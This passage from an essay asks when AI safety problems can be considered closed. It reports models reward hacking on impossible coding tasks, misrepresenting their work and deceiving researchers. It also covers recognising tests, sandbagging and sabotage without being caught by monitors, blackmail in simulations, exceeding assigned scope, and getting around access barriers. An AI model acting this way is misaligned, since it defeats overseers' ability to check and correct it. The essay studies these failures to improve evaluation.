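Every rate in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit a test with only 40 trials. If so, the default rates differ by three trials and show no clear improvement. The fall from 37.5% to 12.5% in the last column is harder to explain by chance. But instructions do not reliably prevent cheating. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, Opus 4.6 cheated more often when told not to (31.6%) than by default (24.0%).

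Later models cheat less on some tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from an unfinished benchmark of environments that tempt agents to take shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, and its rate was close to zero in almost every environment. The author briefly thought that Anthropic might have "solved" straightforward reward hacking, and that grader bugs explained the few recorded cases.

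A closer look showed that the grader was right. Fable had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, which hid what its solutions really did. In one environment, adding a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable's cheating from 34% to 7%, but barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Fable also exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. The author describes these results, from a couple of days' work, as very tentative. Still, they show how someone could have declared the problem closed based on a low score and been wrong within hours.

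Reward hacking also distorts tests of ability. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, compared models' scores on programming benchmarks under standard conditions and under stricter ones meant to stop them from finding known fixes. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 91% to 82%. Cursor concluded that reward hacking was far more common in newer models than in older ones, although GPT models did not show the same increase.

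The history of reward exploitation fits "obsolete" better than "solved". No one found a general way to stop agents from exploiting a faulty reward. The leading systems depended less on such rewards for a few years, and the hazard returned when developers went back to them.

### Did language models solve the problem of specifying values?

Researchers at MIRI had long written about the problem of telling a powerful AI system which outcomes people value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, imagined a genie asked to get someone's mother out of a building, which it does by throwing her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. In both stories, the instruction leaves out most of what the person wants.

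Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 had shown part of this problem to be easier than MIRI had suggested. His argument depends on keeping apart three things that an AI system might have:

- an understanding of human values somewhere inside it
- a function that people can consult, which judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would
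- a motivation to act on those values.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected advanced systems to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 was motivated by them. He argued that people could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good and usually get a reasonable answer. He thought GPT-4 was probably on the way to providing an adequate function for judging outcomes, and that MIRI had described specifying such a function as hard.

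He had some textual support. In a 2016 paper, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". The 2017 talk treated choosing the objective and making the system pursue it as separate tasks, both critical. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had written an essay about a genie that "knows but doesn't care", which people often cite as a warning about AI systems that ignore their instructions. Barnett pointed out that Bensinger's genie follows its instructions too exactly and doesn't care about the intention behind them.

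All three MIRI researchers disputed this reading in the discussion below Barnett's essay. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values mattered because nobody has a reliable way to put any chosen goal into an AI system's preferences, and a complicated goal gives that process more chances to go wrong. He compared progress in prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. The bearings might be part of the machine, but making them was never the obstacle. Soares added that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does not single out goals that a very powerful system could safely pursue to the limit.

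Bensinger argued that motivation is likely to be harder to get right than understanding. False beliefs cause mistakes across many tasks, so training tends to correct them, but a system with bad preferences can be just as good at astrophysics. Another participant, 1a3orn, answered that developers can fill the training data with examples of good conduct, so that training penalises bad preferences too. Bensinger replied that a system with some unrelated goal might behave well in training because it had worked out that this would serve its goal. It would then earn the same reward as a system with the intended preferences, so training would not penalise its goal.

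The older texts support both readings, sometimes in the same passage. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, warned that a system must be built to pursue the intended goals, not just to work out what they are. Yudkowsky says this was his point all along. But the agenda also called it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks, which is much closer to the problem Barnett had in mind. Bensinger accepted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to be so good with language so early, and that MIRI should have been more explicit about the difficulty of getting a system to pursue the intended goal.

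If Barnett is right, specifying values and instilling them were separate problems, and the first could be close to closed for systems built on language models, at least for outcomes that an ordinary person can judge from a description. If Yudkowsky is right, there was only ever one problem, and GPT-4 did not come close to closing it. The problem of motivation remains open in both cases. The dispute is mostly about how much encouragement to take from GPT-4, and it was hard to settle because nobody had written down beforehand what result would count as success.

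The return of reinforcement learning casts doubt on even the limited closure. If a developer uses a language model's verdicts as the reward for training an agent, the agent may find outcomes that the judge approves of by mistake, as the boat found the lagoon. A judge that does well on ordinary cases can do badly on the unusual ones that an agent discovers while searching for a high score. The impossible coding tasks also suggest that being able to recognise cheating isn't enough to prevent it. Opus 4.7 cheated in 45% of runs when it wasn't told not to, and much less when it was, so it could evidently recognise cheating in many cases.

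A year later, Barnett restated his main claim more simply, saying that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, rather than taking them to a literal extreme as the old stories predicted. That remains a fair description of most everyday use. But this behavior depends on the models having learned from human text. An agent that learned from reward alone, as the agents of 2016 did, would lack the knowledge that text provides, so a return to building AI that way should reopen the entry.

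One participant, Vojta Kovarik, proposed a more useful kind of test. He thought current models did care about people's preferences in some sense, but that the problem was to make powerful systems care robustly. He said he would change his mind if developers could make language models resist jailbreaks without separate filters on their inputs or outputs. This test covers only part of the problem, but people on both sides could check whether developers had met it.

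### Do neurons really mix unrelated concepts?

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the calculations inside it, which could eventually provide evidence that behavioural tests can't. A neuron is a small unit in the model that combines many numbers into one and responds strongly to some inputs and not to others. Anthropic (2023) explained that researchers had largely given up on the obvious approach of starting with individual neurons, because many of them respond to seemingly unrelated things. The standard example, from an image-recognition model called Inception v1, responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

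The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and then studied that model instead of the original network.

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the early evidence for superposition. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread that evidence. He retrained Inception v1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to at least 99%. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that he now thinks the famous neuron was responding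 to a V shape that cats and cars share.

Cammarata also looked at Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, he estimated that about 90% had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He thinks most apparent mixing comes from one job expanding into related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". He calls all this a working hypothesis and says the exact percentages depend on how one counts weak responses and closely related jobs.

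In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's calculations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. If this is right, one of the main reasons for training a sparse autoencoder as a second model is weaker than it seemed.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output, as well as what makes them respond. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to unrelated subjects, but its output has a single meaning. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This measure differs from Cammarata's 90%, so neither figure confirms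 the other.

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and doesn't think it makes the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. Potts's objection is partly about whether the essay's claim is true, while Hilton's would apply even if it were.

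Cammarata's colleagues published a technical companion in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). For each token, they kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the relevant parts of one Qwen model, and the model's prediction loss rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then used that 2.9% rise as the limit for 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed per token rose about twentyfold, so tracing a single prediction could take more work as models grow, even if each neuron is interpretable.

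If Cammarata is right that the entry "neurons mix unrelated concepts" rested on a mistaken reading of a few examples, the entry may dissolve. The debate is only weeks old, so closing the entry now would be premature. Even if the dissolution is confirmed, the hazard behind the entry would remain, because people still couldn't tell what a model is doing or is about to do. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for safety work. Neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

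The dissolution could also be temporary. According to Cammarata, the late layers of the original Inception v1 were hard to read partly because of faults in its architecture, and engineers later fixed such faults for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Future engineers could accidentally undo those fixes. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know whether the findings apply to the leading labs' unpublished architectures, and suggests that they may stop applying if fully recurrent networks, which repeatedly feed their own results back into themselves, become the norm. A sensible condition for reopening the problem would be that the same kind of audit finds many mixed neurons in a new architecture.

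### What a new paradigm does to each kind of evidence

Test suites become outdated fastest. A perfect score in the tomato world is almost no evidence about whether a coding agent will tamper with its tests, and researchers had to build new tests for coding agents almost from scratch. The gridworlds' design, which pairs a visible reward with a hidden score, has lasted better. The impossible tasks have the same structure, with visible checks for the agent to pass and a separate judgement about whether it cheated.

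A proof stays true, but it may come to apply only to systems that nobody builds. The 2016 theorem about Q-learning and interruption is still correct, but it covers few of the systems that now matter.

Impossibility results tend to carry over better, because they often rule out a whole class of systems regardless of how they were trained. Thornley's theorems about shutdown apply to any agent whose preferences meet his conditions, whether those preferences come from a reward function or from text. After each change, researchers still have to check whether the new agents meet those conditions. Training on long tasks with clear goals could produce agents that come closer to meeting them than the chatbots of 2023 did, which would make the theorems more relevant.

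Deployment records have to start again after a change in how AI is built. Developers already start a new record for each model. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, a rate comparable to that of Claude Mythos 5. When two models do similar work and come from similar training, the older record is at least a reasonable starting point for the newer one. After a change of paradigm, the older record is much less useful. A billion chats with a model that had no tools would not show how often an agent with network access tries to get around a restriction.

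Expert opinion can adapt to a new kind of system before any data exist, but it also carries old mistakes forward. Cammarata writes that the circuit used to introduce superposition was the only one of its kind he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published example. If someone had polled interpretability researchers in 2024 on whether to study neurons directly, most would probably have said no, in good part because of a few shared examples.

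Definitions survive best when the way AI is built changes. The 2016 description of reward hacking fits equally well a cleaning robot that disables its own vision and a coding agent that writes the expected answers into its program. Without that definition, researchers might have listed the agent's behaviour as a new problem and missed what earlier work had found.

A closure is more likely to survive, or at least to fail visibly, if its scope is defined by the features of the paradigm that the evidence depended on. Someone closing reward hacking for chatbots in 2022 could have limited the closure to models trained on text and human ratings, and required reopening it if developers began rewarding models for passing automatic checks. The problem would then have been reopened as soon as that training began, before anyone caught a coding agent cheating.

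## Does a closure survive more capable systems?

A closure may no longer hold for a more capable model, even if developers build that model the same way as the last one. The new model may be better at finding software flaws, working alone for long periods or detecting that a conversation is a test. Any of these abilities can undermine the evidence for the closure, even if the model has no greater tendency to misbehave.

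### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can start to affect behaviour from one version to the next. For example, a sentence mentioning a benchmark sharply reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but not by Fable 5.1.

A test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows why this matters for closing a problem. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag", and planted a second flag in the software that runs the exercise, outside the system the model was supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

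OpenAI had not built training environments to match this test, so the result could reflect a general improvement. But Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions the result of the planted-flag test partly on these grounds. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its caveats, noting that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

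Claude models recognise tests too. *Claude Mythos* (Rathod, 2026), a blog post about the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a figure of 29%. The figures come from different tests, so they don't show that Astra is the more aware model.

A simple calculation shows how much such a figure matters. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate p when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does, and that it recognises a fraction a of tests. If n tests produce no failures, the rule of three becomes:

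p ≈ 3/((1 − a) · n)

With 1,000 clean tests and no awareness, the upper bound on p is 0.3%. If a is 41.1%, the bound rises only to about 0.5%, and a developer could offset that increase by running more tests. If a is 90%, the bound rises to 3%.

But the formula holds only if the model is equally likely to recognise every test. A planted flag or a chance to blackmail someone may look more artificial than a routine task, so the model may recognise nearly all the tests that would tempt it to misbehave. In that case, more tests of the same kind would not help. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so a count of recognised tests based on its written reasoning can be too low.

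Researchers can look for this unspoken awareness in the model's internal activity. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to measure it and to suppress the internal representations associated with it. If suppressing them makes a model misbehave more, its earlier good behaviour probably depended partly on recognising the test. Anthropic had tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misbehaviour increased in some tests. Suppressing one representation can disturb other parts of a model's behaviour, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is a useful check on a benchmark score that looks good enough to close a problem.

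### Safety that rested on inability

A model may have a clean record because it can't do much harm, or can't hide the harm it does. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low. They gave limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of safeguards or alignment training. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described their review as questioning the method while affirming that risk was low.

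Inability is also central to Anthropic's argument. The first claim in its August risk report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the abilities a model would need to pursue a hidden goal without getting caught. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with Mythos Preview, explains that Anthropic believed earlier models could not reliably hide a coherent misaligned goal across a very large number of uses. So if one of them had been pursuing such a goal, people would probably have seen warning signs, and they had seen none.

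The deployment record's value as evidence therefore depends on the claim about inability, because a model that could hide its goal would leave the same clean record as one without such a goal. Anthropic considers the possibility that a misaligned model might decide it can't risk being caught, and so do nothing noticeable for many months. It judged this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, again because of their limited covert capabilities. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but its confidence rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. That evidence would be weaker for a model better at concealment.

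Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 more than previous models had improved on their predecessors, so Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with earlier models. It rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than before. By August, the rating for misalignment had risen to "low", as the blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

OpenAI has already found some of these covert abilities in GPT-6 Astra. When instructed to evade monitoring, the model could sandbag an evaluation (deliberately do badly in it) without being detected. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. It controlled its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

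These results mean that nobody could close the problem of covert sabotage for Astra by arguing that it lacks the ability. They don't show that Astra hides anything on its own initiative, and OpenAI found that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Better monitoring could replace some of the lost evidence. According to Forkast, monitors that see only a model's actions worked better on Astra than on Sol, even though Astra's reasoning was less informative.

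### Fixes that don't pass to the next model

GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it misrepresented its work a quarter as often in coding tasks chosen to encourage dishonesty.

The planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on authorised scope and one on reporting its own actions, according to OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI had intended to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, but in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*).

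If someone had closed either problem for "Astra models" in early September, the closure would have been wrong before the end of the month. The tests still worked, because OpenAI reran them on the new model and cancelled the launch. A closure should end research on a problem within its scope, but testing should continue.

A fix can fail to carry over to a new model because it usually consists of training, which developers have to repeat for each model. Anthropic believes its models' tendency to blackmail came from the initial training on text, and that later training had not suppressed it enough. A new model trained on similar text may acquire the same tendency. If it is also more capable, the same amount of corrective training may not be enough, or may work only in the situations that the training covers.

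The hazard can also reappear in another form. In 2026, a year after the first blackmail results, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported four more failures by leading models in simulations: covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later, and coaching whistleblowers. A near-zero blackmail rate would not show whether a model does any of these things.

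Evidence about how misalignment arises may not carry over to more capable systems either. In experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 models, Anthropic found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. Anthropic has limited confidence that this also holds for Mythos Preview, because that model is much more capable.

### When people can no longer judge the work

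In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger is positive about current models. If he had to choose between the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection and those a typical person would reach, he would probably choose Claude's, though he thinks it would be close. But he argues that the hard parts of alignment are still to come, including overseeing systems smarter than their overseers and making sure that a model behaves well for reasons that will still apply in new situations, not because good behaviour happened to be rewarded in training.

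Researchers today can usually read a model's answer and tell whether it is acceptable, so they can correct the model and check the correction. Good results under these conditions don't show that the same methods will work when nobody can judge the answers.

*Alignment is not solved*, an essay in Jan Leike's newsletter, says that people now read models' outputs when they create training data, examine transcripts and measure progress. Once models' actions are too complex to understand, it says, improving alignment would be more like raising the score on a test that researchers can't look at and don't fully trust. The errors that reviewers miss in automated research would then also be harder to find.

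The essay also reports little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear right answer, even though Leike's team focused its oversight research on them for much of 2025. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has trusted labels don't benefit from reasoning. If so, these tasks are a poor substitute for the ones where superhuman reasoning would matter, and success on them would not justify declaring the oversight problem closed.

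### The case that alignment has kept pace

Greater capability can also remove failures, but larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) collected 11 such tasks through a public contest that began in 2022. In one of them, a model had to end a famous saying with an unusual word. Larger models were more likely to ignore the instruction and complete the saying with its usual ending.

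The trend often reversed in still larger models. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on the same 11 tasks, and only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six others, performance fell and then rose again as models grew. Extrapolating the earlier trend on those six would have led to the wrong prediction that performance would keep falling.

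The GPT-6 Astra card has more recent evidence. OpenAI placed models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted harmful outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. The deployed agent normally also receives a confirmation policy, which states when it must ask the user before acting.

| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | Harmful outcomes with the policy |
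|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Astra did nearly as well without the policy as with it, so it seems to have needed much less explicit instruction about when to be careful. But greater capability alone probably doesn't explain this, because among the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol beat Terra on most of the card's medical benchmarks yet caused more harmful outcomes. OpenAI also changed its alignment training for Astra, from the initial training data to the grading of later exercises, and the table can't separate the effect of those changes from that of greater capability.

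Some of the gains appeared on tests that OpenAI built after Astra's training was complete. In one test, the model met a barrier it should have respected, such as an access-denied message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another, a second model refused permission for an action. Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Neither test could have influenced the training, so these gains suggest a general change.

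Resistance to prompt injection also improved, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. On OpenAI's internal test of instructions hidden in outside content, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about 18-fold. On 1,810 attacks selected by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about threefold. The second measure is more demanding because it gives the attacker repeated attempts. Real attackers usually get them too, so the internal result alone would make the problem look closer to closed than it is.

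A comment on Hubinger's essay argued that alignment is on track because several protections work together: models learn a great deal about goodness from text, earlier aligned models can help with later ones, and developers can monitor both written reasoning and internal activity. Hubinger agreed that current investment was working for current models, but expected the problem to become substantially harder. Some of these protections have since weakened. For instance, Astra's written reasoning is a poorer guide than Sol's.

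A falling failure rate also doesn't guarantee less harm. In a simulation of internal coding work, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than Sol. If people gave it three times as many tasks, the total would still rise by about 41%. Each failure can also do more damage. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by essentially all available measures, but warned that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because of its skill in cybersecurity. In the earlier rule for closing a problem, L can therefore rise faster than p falls.

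### Writing a capability limit into a closure

A closure can avoid some of these difficulties by covering only systems up to a stated level of ability. Anthropic's 2025 assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is a precedent. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its conclusion would also apply to future models within a specified scope. Anthropic's current safety policy requires a new discussion of risk when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already assessed.

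People can disagree about what counts as "significantly", and a general increase in ability may not be the change that matters. A better limit specifies the ability that would undermine the evidence.

| Evidence for the closure | Capability limit | Measurement that triggers a new check |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated benchmark | Models recognise tests no more often than those already tested | Evaluation awareness rises, or misbehaviour increases when researchers suppress it |
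| Proof | Models can't break the proof's assumptions | A model finds and exploits unknown flaws in similar software |
| Demonstrated absence | Models can't reliably evade the monitor | The monitor catches less of the misbehaviour that testers ask a model to hide |
| Expert consensus | Experts can still check the models' work | Experts miss more of the errors that testers plant in it |

Even a closure backed by a proof needs a limit. The email assistant's closure, for example, also depends on the model having no other route to a mail server. Mythos Preview can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and a model with that skill might create another route. The theorem would still be true, but engineers should recheck the closure as soon as a model shows this ability, before any email is sent that way.

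When a closure rests on demonstrated absence, its limit can be a number. Suppose a team closes a problem after 3,000 clean sessions with a monitor that catches 90% of failures, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.11%. If a new model hides its failures well enough that the monitor catches only 30% of them, the bound from the same record rises to about 0.33%. If the team had promised to keep the rate below 0.2%, it would have to reopen the problem, even though nobody had seen a failure.

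A model that deliberately does badly on a test of covert ability would seem to be within the limit, and according to Transformer, OpenAI said it would probably be unable to catch Astra sandbagging covertly. Teams can therefore add cruder triggers that don't depend on the model's cooperation, such as a large increase in training compute or in how long people let the model work unsupervised. An expiry date would also help because, as Cotra points out, there are no settled methods for measuring whether stronger systems might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months.

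The check also has to come early enough to be useful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. It appeared in November, nearly four months later. Some checks now come sooner. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the alignment of an early version of Mythos Preview before wide internal use, and OpenAI now requires its Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them. Running the capability measurements at the same stage would show whether an old closure still covers the new model before anyone relies on it.

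## What do other fields require before they close a listed problem?

Mathematicians, health officials, nuclear regulators and accident investigators also keep lists of open problems, with written rules for removing an entry. Some of these rules require far more evidence than any rule alignment researchers have proposed. Others allow an entry to be closed while the danger remains.

### Mathematics: a proof, then a two-year wait

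The Clay Mathematics Institute sets unusually strict conditions for its Millennium Prize Problems. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, survive at least two years of scrutiny, and gain general acceptance among mathematicians around the world. The solution must also answer the questions in the problem's official description. If the institute then thinks the solution merits detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area, before making its decision.

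Under these rules, the institute pays nothing for a partial solution or an answer to a closely related question. If someone finds a counterexample but the problem remains open in a reworded form, the institute may pay a small award from other funds and keep the main prize. It can reconsider a refusal when new information appears, but only after another two years. The rules contain no procedure for withdrawing a prize.

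The institute also gives no reasons for its decisions and normally keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years. That may suit a prize, but it would be a poor model for a safety list, because outsiders could not tell which evidence a closure depended on or notice when that evidence stopped applying.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. It was correct, as the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) the next day, after confirming four things:

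- The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- Several independently written proof checkers accept the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a log showing that, by the evening of the first day, all 175,187 files had compiled and two independently written checkers had accepted the full proof. Two of the checkers used in the final certification come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. This matters because Lean had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through.

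A checked proof can settle this problem because the problem is a formal statement. The statement does not describe a separate hazard that it might fail to capture, and no built system has to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The main remaining risk is that someone wrote the statement down incorrectly.

Misstating a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, is easier than it sounds. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the two-line version is false, because setting a, b and c to zero satisfies the equation. An expert would spot this at once, but the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600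 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

Checked code can also prove something other than a paper's main result. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. For around 38 of these, the code does not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

This trouble did not arise with the Riemann hypothesis because other people had written the statement before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described adding it to Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where experts then vetted it. If Alpöge had weakened the statement to make it easier to prove, the comparison tools would have detected the difference.

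The Clay institute has not awarded the prize. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), it called the proof's announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but said that reaching "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It acknowledged that its rules date from a time when computers were much worse at checking proofs, but defended the slow process, arguing that acceptance should depend on understanding as well as correctness.

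The Lean community and the institute are therefore closing different questions. If Lean accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody would need to do more research to find out whether the hypothesis is true, but people would still need to work out why it is true and whether the ideas in the proof apply elsewhere. The same could happen with a machine-written theorem about an AI system. Engineers could rely on the theorem for the system it covers without understanding the proof, but they would probably need to understand the proof to know which parts still hold after the system's design changes.

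#### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A solution to the Clay problem must prove that the quantum version of the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof of existence for the pure theory, which leaves out matter such as quarks. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了* (2026), a report in Chinese, pointed out that this was only half of the problem. The mass gap remains open, so the whole problem is still unsolved under Clay's rules. A research list could reasonably remove just the existence question, because a mathematician working on the mass gap can now take existence as given.

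Accepting even this half took longer than certifying the Riemann proof. OpenAI asked a committee of five outside experts to check the work, and in early November it was still comparing the formal definitions with the ones physicists and mathematicians use. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

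The theorem OpenAI offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the object OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction builds on.

The committee kept the material private while it worked, which frustrated many mathematicians (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*). It put the existence proof online around 10 November. On 25 November, it defended a short delay for checking but accepted that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. It then released everything else it held, marked as unassessed.

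Physicists had used Yang–Mills theory for decades and largely agreed on what it should look like, but five experts still had to repair the test for a solution. People judging a proof that an AI assistant is honest would have no such agreed description to compare it with.

### Smallpox: searching for a case that isn't there

The last naturally occurring case of smallpox began in Somalia on 26 October 1977. On 8 May 1980, the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that the disease was gone, after completing a procedure it had developed country by country.

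The basic requirement for declaring smallpox eradicated was two years without a case, under surveillance good enough to have found one. The length of the wait had a basis in how the disease behaves. Smallpox passes directly from person to person and takes roughly two to three weeks to go from one case to the next, so surviving unseen for two years would have required a chain of about 40 infections. Nearly all of them would have caused a conspicuous rash, and many would have left permanent scars.

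Waiting for a period without reported smallpox cases was not enough on its own, because a country with no working health service would also report none. Searchers went from house to house with pictures of the rash, checked people's faces for scars and sent samples from suspicious cases to laboratories. WHO also offered $1,000 to anyone who reported a confirmed case. If nobody can claim such a reward, that is quite good evidence that the disease is gone, because the money gives people who might otherwise stay silent a reason to report cases.

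Independent international commissions then reviewed the records and visited places they chose themselves, which made it harder for a government to show them only its best districts. Seventy-seven experts from 49 countries took part from 1973 onward. At the end of 1977, WHO set up a Global Commission to judge the worldwide evidence, and its members signed the certificate on 9 December 1979.

The commission required more evidence from countries at higher risk. These had a full visit by an international commission, while others needed only a visit from an expert or a detailed written report. China's last outbreak was believed to have occurred many years earlier, but WHO had played no part in stopping it and had struggled to get a satisfactory account of how it ended. WHO sent a team there in July 1979 because outsiders knew too little about how anyone had looked for cases to be convinced by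 years without reports of any.

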